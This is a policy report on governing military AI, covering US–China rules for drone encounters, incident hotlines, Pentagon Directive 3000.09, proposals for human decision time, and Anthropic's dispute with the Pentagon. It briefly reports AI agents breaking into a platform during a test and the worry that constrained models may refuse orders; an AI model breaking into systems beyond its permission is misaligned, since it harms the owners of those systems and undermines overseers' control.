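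Under a "shoot second" posture, an autonomous system would fire back but never fire first. A government could declare this without waiting for its rivals. Horowitz and Scharre compare it to announcing that you will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. If both sides had followed this rule, the Chinese swarm in the earlier example would not have fired when American drones came within 500 metres. The governments would still have to agree on what counts as shooting. If a drone's cameras suddenly go blank, the cause may be a laser, a jammer or fog, and software that treats all of these as attacks could start the fight that the rule was meant to prevent.

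Horowitz and Scharre say that, ideally, breaking a rule would harm a country's own interests. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for instance, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. But in the First World War, navies stopped obeying prize law because it required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which left the submarine exposed. A shoot-second rule could fail in the same way if the side that waited usually lost its drones.

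The last group of measures concerns nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers could promise that only humans will decide whether to launch them. They could also agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines or other launch platforms that are meant to return. Horowitz and Scharre knew of no country that had deployed such a platform, which should make a ban easier to accept. But the ban would not cover missiles, and it would probably not cover Russia's Status-6, because this nuclear-armed underwater drone is built to travel to its target and explode.

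Under a ban on automated launch, a government could not be sure that its missiles would launch if it lost its leaders. If it feared this, it might strike first or launch on an uncertain warning.

### What a rival can check

Observers cannot tell from a distance whether a drone is remotely piloted or autonomous. Shugart therefore included both kinds in the same rules and recommended that governments regulate behavior that others can see. His report separates what a rival could probably verify from what it probably could not.

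| Probably verifiable | Probably not verifiable |
|---|---|
| A drone's position, speed and altitude | Whether software or a remote pilot controls it |
| Its markings, lights and radio broadcasts | How it will respond to an attack or a close approach |
| Its routine behaviour around other craft | Which state owns it, or whether a contractor operates it |
| Whether some types carry weapons | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |

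This answers the objection for ordinary traffic rules. If a drone cuts across a destroyer's bow, it has broken the rules no matter who or what was steering, and the destroyer's crew can film it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, makes the related point that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of wrongdoing, and easier still when there is no rule the liar can be accused of breaking.

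The measures that matter most in a crisis are harder to check. A rival can't confirm a shoot-second posture before shots are fired, and it can't see whether an uncrewed submarine has a nuclear warhead. An expert Shugart interviewed said that a rule on nuclear weapons might also conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing which ships, submarines or aircraft carry them.

According to CNAS, Chinese officials tend to think that inspections favour the stronger side, and they want trust to come before verification, whereas Western governments hope that verification will build trust. China also prefers multilateral inspection systems to bilateral ones. This complicates Founders Pledge's second principle, since China might accept checks more readily in a larger group.

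### The gap in the US–China agreements

The United States and China already have rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They signed a memorandum in 2014 and added a supplement on encounters between aircraft in 2015. Both navies also follow the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies around the western Pacific adopted in 2014.

These rules seem to leave out uncrewed vessels because of how they define a military vessel. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* notes that the 2014 memorandum refers to the code and to Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. A ship with nobody on board does not obviously meet that test, though a lawyer could argue that its remote operators are its crew.

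The omission has practical effects, as Shugart explains in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at people on the other side's ships, but there is no rule against blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its controls. The memorandum forbids either side to board or salvage the other's military vessels without permission, but this may not protect a vessel that falls outside the definition. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the American crew that launched it was trying to recover it. China returned it five days later. The rules also rely on someone aboard each craft listening to the usual radio frequencies, and they barely cover how two uncrewed aircraft should behave when they meet.

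The 1972 agreement with Russia has a similar gap. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, then hit it, and the drone crashed. Shugart points out that the pilots' behaviour would have broken the agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. But he doubts that better rules would have saved the drone, because the pilots were harassing it on purpose.

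Shugart offers three ways to close the gap with China. The United States could declare, preferably with allies such as Japan and Australia, that it will apply the existing rules to its own drones. It could negotiate a few small amendments with China. Or it could seek a broader agreement that included radio frequencies for contacting drones, a ban on blinding their sensors, a ban on nuclear weapons aboard them, and a signal to warn others that a drone was no longer under its owner's control. A declaration would be quickest, but he thinks it might make China suspicious of American motives.

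Amending the rules would not ensure that anyone followed them. Chinese warships have repeatedly approached American ships in dangerous ways that the rules already cover, including in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023.

### The 2023 grants and workshop

Founders Pledge paid for much of this work. In 2023 its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. On its advice, a fund run by the German charity adviser Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000 for a workshop where experts would look for flaws in the ideas.

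The workshop took place in Washington shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator. According to Founders Pledge, the participants included current and former officials from the Defense and State Departments, active and retired senior officers, diplomats, academics and experts from leading AI companies. Some of them had recently met Chinese experts in unofficial talks and described what they thought China would accept. Shugart and Scharre led a discussion of a draft paper that went through the existing agreements clause by clause. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

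Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution then ran a scenario set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the area and were close to war. Each group of participants imagined how the crisis would develop if the two countries had already adopted a particular set of confidence-building measures.

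Founders Pledge reported only that the exercise had revealed areas for improvement. Shugart concluded more bluntly from scenario exercises that the measures might not work in a full-blown crisis, because governments might set them aside. Leaders might want to use drones, whose loss provokes less anger, for risky moves short of war, and rules of conduct would restrict this.

This weakens the case for the grants, because Founders Pledge had introduced the workshop by asking what could stop a confrontation like the one in the scenario from becoming a catastrophe. Shugart answers that following rules in normal times makes such a crisis less likely to begin. That is plausible and matches the experience with the Soviet navy, but it means donors are mainly paying to prevent peacetime accidents, only some of which would have led towards war.

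CNAS published Shugart's report in March 2024, but neither government appears to have amended the memoranda as he recommended. The idea has had more success among experts. Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, also argued for an agreement in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, saying that states need a protocol for skirmishes between autonomous systems before one occurs. Confidence-building measures were on the timetable when the UN experts on autonomous weapons met in March 2024, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2024). These developments show growing interest, but there is no sign that the grants caused them.

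### Track II talks and the Biden–Xi statement

Founders Pledge has also funded Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states. Participants can float ideas that their governments have not approved, and their promises are not binding. CNAS lists this informality as both the main advantage and the main limit of the talks. The talks can also help indirectly, because participants learn which words the other side finds threatening and some later take government jobs. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and security since 2019.

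On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress put a similar policy into American law a few weeks later. Founders Pledge says it funded US–China dialogues on AI before these steps, but the timing alone does not show that the dialogues contributed to them.

The statement was short and not binding. It covered one of the dangers that Maas and colleagues described, a machine that authorises a launch, but not software that warns of an attack or advises the president. The new element was China's agreement, though China gave up little if it had no plans to automate a launch. Officials in both countries can still cite the statement if a general or a contractor later proposes automation.

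### The 2026 channel for AI incidents

The two governments went further in September 2026, after President Trump met Xi in Washington, agreeing to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council calls it AI. Xi said AI should always be under human control, while Trump said before the meeting that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

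The channel resembles the hotline in the autonomous incidents proposal, but it seems to be meant for different emergencies and may not cover a collision between two drones near the Spratly Islands. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on incidents that caused serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

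Such a channel could still reduce the risk of war. If an American agent broke into a Chinese military network by accident, China might take it for the start of an attack, and a prompt warning could prevent that mistake. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo pointed out that a government can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Both countries would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A low threshold for sharing would reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit, and a high one might delay the warning until the damage was done.

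In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the month's talks had not yet taken place. The agreement created an expectation that each side would warn the other, but public statements did not yet explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

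### Declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing countries promise to review weapons for legality, test them thoroughly, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that clause before other countries signed up in November 2023.

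A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in the same month as the American declaration. The United States and China both supported the statement from that first summit. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a longer document but China did not. Spain hosted the third summit. The organisers postponed it from September 2025 to February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed its declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign.

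The summits have therefore lost the two countries that matter most under Founders Pledge's second principle. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, connects this to a change in American policy. A commission advising the summits had recommended that no AI system ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike, and that governments set up a permanent dialogue on military AI. By then, Trump's National Security Strategy was promising American dominance in autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

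A declaration that the leading powers have not joined might still influence them. Shugart suggests that agreement among like-minded states can create "islands" of accepted behaviour that outsiders gradually join. This is plausible for rules about lights and radio frequencies, because navies that exercise together need common procedures. It is less plausible for restraints that would put a country at a disadvantage in war.

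### Unanswered hotlines and cheap promises

China has often refused to talk to the American military when tensions were highest. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior official in Beijing. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

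Shugart thinks these refusals are deliberate, because China treats military contact as a reward for good behaviour and wants the United States to feel that operating near China is dangerous. If he is right, China has less reason to make accidents unlikely. More encouragingly, Chinese military doctrine stresses keeping control during a crisis, and in 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, publicly recommended measures on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

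If a rival government might not answer the phone, the most useful measures are those that work without a conversation. A drone can show its lights and keep its distance whether or not the two governments are speaking. The proposed signal for a drone that is out of control also needs no reply, but the other side might not believe it, because a government could easily send the same signal to excuse a deliberate attack.

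Shugart's own proposals can be criticized for relying on promises that are easy to make. His broader agreement would let either country exempt its drones from every measure except the nuclear ones, at any time and for as long as it wanted. This might persuade China to sign, but the other rules would be weakest when a government was tempted to break them. Horowitz and Scharre argue that cheating on a promise of human control over nuclear launch would do little harm, since most states would sign only if they already intended to keep control, but for the same reason the promise would change little.

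Weak promises can still limit harm. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their soldiers fought there in June 2020, they used fists and clubs. At least 24 soldiers died, but guns would probably have killed many more. Since then both sides have regularly broken the border agreements. Shugart warns that broken rules can also make things worse, because a government may treat a violation as grounds for retaliation. A drone that ignored a right-of-way rule could then cause more trouble than having no rule at all.

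Some measures could backfire by improving a rival's weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that countries share information about how they test military AI, so that competition doesn't push unreliable weapons into service. But a rival that learned to test its weapons properly would have better ones, so the value of sharing depends on whether an enemy drone is more dangerous when it malfunctions or when it works.

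### Whether rules legitimise the weapons

Supporters of a ban have reason to worry that rules of conduct would make autonomous weapons seem normal. Shugart considers it probably inevitable that militaries will deploy large numbers of them at sea and in the air, and recommends that the United States and its allies focus on confidence-building measures instead of arms control. If officials accept this, they may treat an incidents agreement as proof that they have dealt with the problem. The American preference for a non-binding result at the UN somewhat supports this worry, since Washington could point to its political declaration as an alternative to a treaty.

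The two approaches mostly concern different weapons, however. The main ban that campaigners want covers weapons that target people, while an incidents agreement would govern how ships and aircraft behave around each other. The 1972 agreement did not make warships more acceptable, because there was no prospect of abolishing them, and uncrewed patrol boats are unlikely to be abolished either. A government could support that ban and still want its drones to keep a safe distance from Chinese ones.

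The conflict would become real if negotiators wrote rules of conduct for anti-personnel weapons, such as how a drone should signal before it attacks. They could avoid this by restricting the agreement to encounters between military vessels and aircraft, and by stating in the text that it does not make any weapon lawful.

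## National law, procurement rules and AI companies' limits on military use

A government can limit its own weapons without waiting for a rival to agree. In the United States, a Pentagon directive sets the main rules on autonomous weapons, Congress has added a few of its own, and some AI companies have tried to restrict what the military does with their products. In 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive, senators tried to require human control by law, and the Pentagon blacklisted an AI company that refused to drop its limits.

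### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 binds the Defense Department but is not a law, so the department can change it without asking Congress. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might satisfy this rule by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch, without ever seeing the target itself. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in Pentagon policy.

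The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is more specific about design. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs, which the machine performs, and how to switch functions off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

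Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before they reach the forces. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or intended environment have changed substantially.

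Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against missiles, such as the Phalanx. Another covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed ships against other machines. An American system that fired on Chinese drones to protect an uncrewed patrol boat might therefore never have had a senior review, even though such an encounter could start an accidental clash. A small drone that chose people to attack would need a review. So would the Altius if it had an autonomous mode, even if its users always kept an operator in the loop.

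The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, except for its legal part, "in cases of urgent military need". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticises this waiver and the vagueness of "appropriate". It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. In 2019, seven years after the policy's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson told the news site Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had waived it.

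Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* provides for notifying Congress of such waivers. Notification lets legislators ask questions but doesn't give them a veto.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by Just Security, is to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains". The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version still seems to be the latest one available to the public.

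In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a new text shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment. He also asked how it would prevent weapons from killing American troops, and whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident so that allies would stop hosting American bases. Because Gallego assumes the weapons are useful and questions only whether they will work, his objections have a better chance of persuading Pentagon officials than a moral case for a ban.

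Others want the directive to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This could bring systems like Maven under review even though a person still formally approves each attack.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions but that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and it warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply and the doctrine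 can both be true, since the reply covers only present practice.

### Nuclear launch, and Britain's policy

Congress has put human control of nuclear launch into statute, though only as a statement of policy. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty and withholds no funds. A 2023 Senate bill would have denied funds for a launch by any autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

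A president could obey Section 1638 and still rely on AI for warning or advice. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the 2022 American defence strategy, which required a human in the loop for any launch but did not mention AI that gives advice. The paper recommends that governments forbid AI from making launch decisions, even under human oversight, and ban or tightly limit AI advice on nuclear strategy.

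Britain has made the same kind of promise about its own nuclear weapons, but its policy on other weapons differs from America's. In 2022 the government said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, whereas the American directive gives officials a way to approve them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider Britain's 2024 guidance a stronger start than the directive, because it proposes certification, outside audits and a list of decisions that humans may not delegate to machines. But the guidance is not binding either, and it does not specify how to test a model that keeps changing after the army has bought it.

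### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, wants Congress to set a firmer limit. *Hands on the Trigger*, which it published in April 2026, proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if Congress was notified. Defences that cannot wait, such as those against missiles, would be exempt.

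The argument starts from how machine learning fails. Older systems such as Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, follow rules that people wrote, so engineers can work out afterwards why one fired. A model that learned from examples may fail without warning when its surroundings differ from those examples. Maven's image recognition had learned from pictures taken around Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it was of little use to the Americans for following refugees until they added satellite images of Ukraine. An enemy can also cause mistakes on purpose. Researchers have made software read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by putting a few pieces of tape on it. A person might notice such errors, but only if they have time to look.

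ARI chose five seconds because research suggests that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps up to about seven. But one of the studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars, and an officer looking at an unfamiliar street through a drone's camera may well need longer than a driver.

The Patriot accidents of 2003 are the paper's main examples, but they fit the proposal badly. The crew that shot down a British Tornado had less than ten seconds. The army then put its launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until somebody acted. In the next accident, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. ARI concludes that an operator with ten seconds or less is not really in control, which implies that the proposed five seconds is too short. The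 Patriot would also probably qualify for the exemption for urgent defences. The paper answers that five seconds is a bare minimum and helps only if operators also have good training and clear displays.

Swarms pose a practical problem because an operator who spent five seconds on each of 100 targets would need more than eight minutes. If a single five-second pause covered all 100, the operator would have an average of a twentieth of a second per target.

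### When the links are jammed

The most serious objection to a minimum is that a military following it could lose battles. A drone that must wait for a person's approval cannot attack once jamming cuts it off from that person. If American drones had to wait and Chinese drones did not, China could stop many American attacks by jamming alone, and the soldiers who depended on those attacks would be in danger.

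ARI calls jamming the strongest military case for autonomy. It replies that jamming also cuts off the person who could have corrected the machine, so the risk of a terrible mistake is highest when autonomy is most needed. This reply is correct but unlikely to persuade a commander who is losing.

A better reply is that a person can often choose the target before the link fails. The paper quotes Scharre's point that homing missiles need no instructions after launch, so people only have to stay in charge of authorising targets. Ukrainian pilots already choose targets this way for drones that can finish an attack alone. But this doesn't work when nobody knows beforehand where the targets will be, as with tanks that scatter while the drones are on their way.

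The waiver is meant for such cases. In a war over Taiwan, though, both sides would jam each other constantly, and American commanders would probably want a waiver for the whole campaign. The rule would then have the least effect in the kind of war that most worries Founders Pledge. It would matter mostly in smaller operations, where links are reliable and five seconds make little difference, and it could still prevent deaths there.

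The paper also proposes that an AI system meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability, among other things, before the Pentagon awards a contract. This proposal does not depend on a working radio link. The supplier would also provide a document listing the gaps in the system's training data, the conditions it was tested in, its known failures and the missions it should not be used for. An officer could then see, for example, that software trained on data from one region had never been tested in another.

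### Bills in Congress

Congress has taken up a looser version of the idea. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the bill with rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

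The bill was not yet final in October 2026. According to National Law Review, the same Senate text would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and authority over testing. The senators evidently want more of these weapons as well as some control over them.

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility", from the headline about Kelly's provision, could mean little, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that no person approved. The existing directive also already holds officers responsible for the weapons they use. A statute's advantage is that a defense secretary could not remove it with a new memo.

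### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, an AI company with personal and financial ties to effective altruism, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). American forces reportedly used its model Claude in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and later, through Maven, in the war with Iran.

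Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. The objection to autonomous weapons could lapse as the technology improves. Neither limit stopped officers from using Claude to find and rank targets for people to approve, so the limits would have done little to reduce automation bias or slow the pace of war.

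The Pentagon, by contrast, issued three memoranda on 9 January 2026 meant to make the department "AI-first" and speed up its adoption of AI to a wartime pace, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the new policy required suppliers to let the military use their models for "any lawful use".

Negotiations with Anthropic failed at the end of February. Trump banned the company's products throughout the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Governments normally reserve this label for suppliers that might be working for an enemy. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

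Anthropic sued in two courts, saying that the government was punishing it for its opinions and that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other.

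According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she did not think a company that openly enforces limits on its own product was the kind of danger the law was meant to address.

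The Pentagon's worry is a reasonable ground for buying from another company. An army cannot plan around software that may refuse an order, and many people would object to a company deciding what elected leaders may do with weapons. But the worry is a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth had tried to do.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the wider bans remained blocked. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including seeking review by the full appeals court.

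### What other companies accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said its contract barred the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard.

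OpenAI's limit sounds like Anthropic's, but it may rule out little because it depends on the directive, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. That dependence also makes the rewriting of the directive more important. If suppliers must accept any lawful use, the only remaining limits are the law and the military's own rules.

Like Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018, the dispute shows how little one company can restrain a government that has other suppliers. If every leading company had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or use worse models, and the result might have been different. But competitors gain from taking a contract that another company has refused, and agreeing together to refuse it might break competition law.

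In February, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to turn the limits into law.

### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge for companies and researchers not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries signed, as did 2,400 individuals, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). They included Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. The pledge covered weapons that kill people without a human decision, but not remotely piloted drones or systems that only defend against other weapons.

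Two of the best-known signatories have since moved towards military work. In February 2025 Google, DeepMind's parent company, dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which said that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The change did not formally withdraw DeepMind's signature, and it is not evidence that DeepMind has helped to build an autonomous weapon.

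MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Musk co-leads Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare, with Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. The project will identify gaps in American capabilities and propose ways to fill them, and its report is due in January 2027. Musk may not have broken the pledge by co-leading a study, but he would find it hard to recommend more autonomous weapons and still claim that he doesn't support their development.

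Nobody enforces the pledge, and most signatories gave up nothing by signing because they had no plans to make weapons. It may have influenced where some engineers chose to work, though that effect would be hard to detect.

### Rules based on how models behave

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. First, it needs machine learning to work, in a way that brings the risks typical of such models, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. Second, the machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a human oversees it. These criteria are based on what the AI does and how it can fail. Many rules instead depend on whether a weapon is autonomous, which an army can change with a setting.

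These criteria would leave out the older Harpy, which follows radar signals in a simple and predictable way, and probably the Phalanx. They would include Lavender because it advises on whom to kill, so they cover much of the danger from decision-support systems that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss.

A system that met both criteria would have to pass tests in conditions unlike those it was trained for, and the army would keep checking it after deployment. Suppose engineers train a drone on images from many climates but test it only in northern Europe, adjusting it after each mistake. The drone may get better at recognising vehicles in northern Europe but worse in the tropics, and nobody will notice until it is used in combat there.

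Such testing is expensive because serious mistakes may be rare. To be 95% confident that a drone misidentifies fewer than one target in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 consecutive error-free trials. Testing in ten environments would require 30,000, and a software update could invalidate the earlier results. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review after a substantial change, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that it does not define "substantial" for an AI model or specify how often the army should re-examine one that keeps learning.

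Under one proposal, a voluntary group of countries would agree on detailed standards and revise them as the technology changed. Each government would test its own weapons, so it would not have to reveal how they work. This makes the plan easier to accept than inspections, but a government could also pass a weapon that had failed. Even honest tests can't reproduce what a clever enemy will do. Because membership would be voluntary, the group may attract mainly countries that already test carefully.

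They also want to ban AI systems that give orders to human soldiers. They argue that people tend to trust fluent, confident software too much, and that soldiers who doubted an order might hesitate to challenge it.

### Who is bound, and who can undo it

| Lever | Who is bound | Who can undo it | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | The American government, including later presidents | Congress, or officials who use a waiver the act allows | None directly |
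| Pentagon directives and buying rules | The armed forces and companies that sell to them | The defense secretary or the president | None directly, though allies may copy them |
| Company limits and pledges | One company and its customers, or whoever signed | The company, or a government that finds another supplier | Can deny them that company's models, but not their own |

An act of Congress is harder to pass than a directive, procurement rule or company limit, but also harder to reverse. Directives and procurement rules are quicker to issue and can be more detailed, which suits testing standards, but the events of 2026 show how easily a president can reopen them. A company can set a limit in a day, before any government has acted, and may be the only one to notice that its model is unreliable. However, it can drop the limit just as quickly, or lose the contract for keeping it.

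None of these rules binds Russia or China, so it matters whether each one weakens American forces. Better testing and human control over nuclear launch do little to weaken them in wartime, because the United States has its own reasons to want both. A delay before every lethal attack could weaken them badly when communications are jammed, so the waiver in ARI's plan matters a great deal.

A national law could still help negotiators. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American promise that the next defense secretary could withdraw, and a promise written into law would be somewhat easier to believe. But if the United States gives up an option by law before talks begin, its diplomats can no longer offer that concession in exchange for one from China.

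## Estimating the expected value of the work

Effective altruists have published few figures on how much good a donation to a treaty campaign, a workshop or a round of US–China talks might do. The most detailed come from a 2020 exchange between Aguirre and Bogosian, who disagreed about whether autonomous weapons would increase or reduce deaths.

### Whether the weapons would save lives in war

Bogosian's case for autonomous weapons starts with the soldiers they would replace. If machines did all the fighting, only civilians would die. If civilians make up half of the people killed in wars, full automation would halve the deaths in each war, and total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as frequent. If civilians make up three-quarters of the dead, an increase of more than a third in the frequency of wars would be enough. Bogosian thought both increases unlikely because governments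 would still fear for their own civilians.

He took the figure of one half from a historical study of wars over several centuries and compared it with recent conflicts. The table applies his reasoning to five of them.

| War | Civilian share of deaths | Increase in such wars that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8–17% | 490–1,150% |
| Iran–Iraq War, 1980–88 | 10–40% | 150–900% |
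| Bosnian War, 1992–95 | 40% | 150% |
| Lebanon War, 1982 | 50–80% | 25–100% |
| Kosovo War, 1998–99 | 73–84% | 19–37% |

These figures mostly leave out people who died later from disease or hunger. Bogosian acknowledged that the Gulf War may have killed several hundred thousand civilians if one counts the damage to public health in Iraq. With 300,000 such deaths, civilians would make up about 72% of all deaths, and a 38% increase in such wars would cancel the benefit. He replied that the alternatives to war, such as economic sanctions, also kill civilians indirectly.

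A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes both armies automate. By Bogosian's figures, the Iraq War killed 4,800 coalition troops, 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 Iraqi civilians. If the coalition alone had replaced its soldiers with machines, about 3% of those people would have lived, and an increase of less than 4% in the number of such wars would have cancelled the benefit. Drones in Ukraine likewise protect their pilots but not the infantry they attack.

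Bogosian answered that some of these extra wars would be worth fighting. He calculated that the American-led campaign against Islamic State had killed its fighters for less than $200,000 each, which he considered cheap compared with what the United States spends to stop a violent criminal or save a few lives at home. A reader objected that a body count is a misleading measure of an intervention's success. Bogosian accepted that the comparison was rough.

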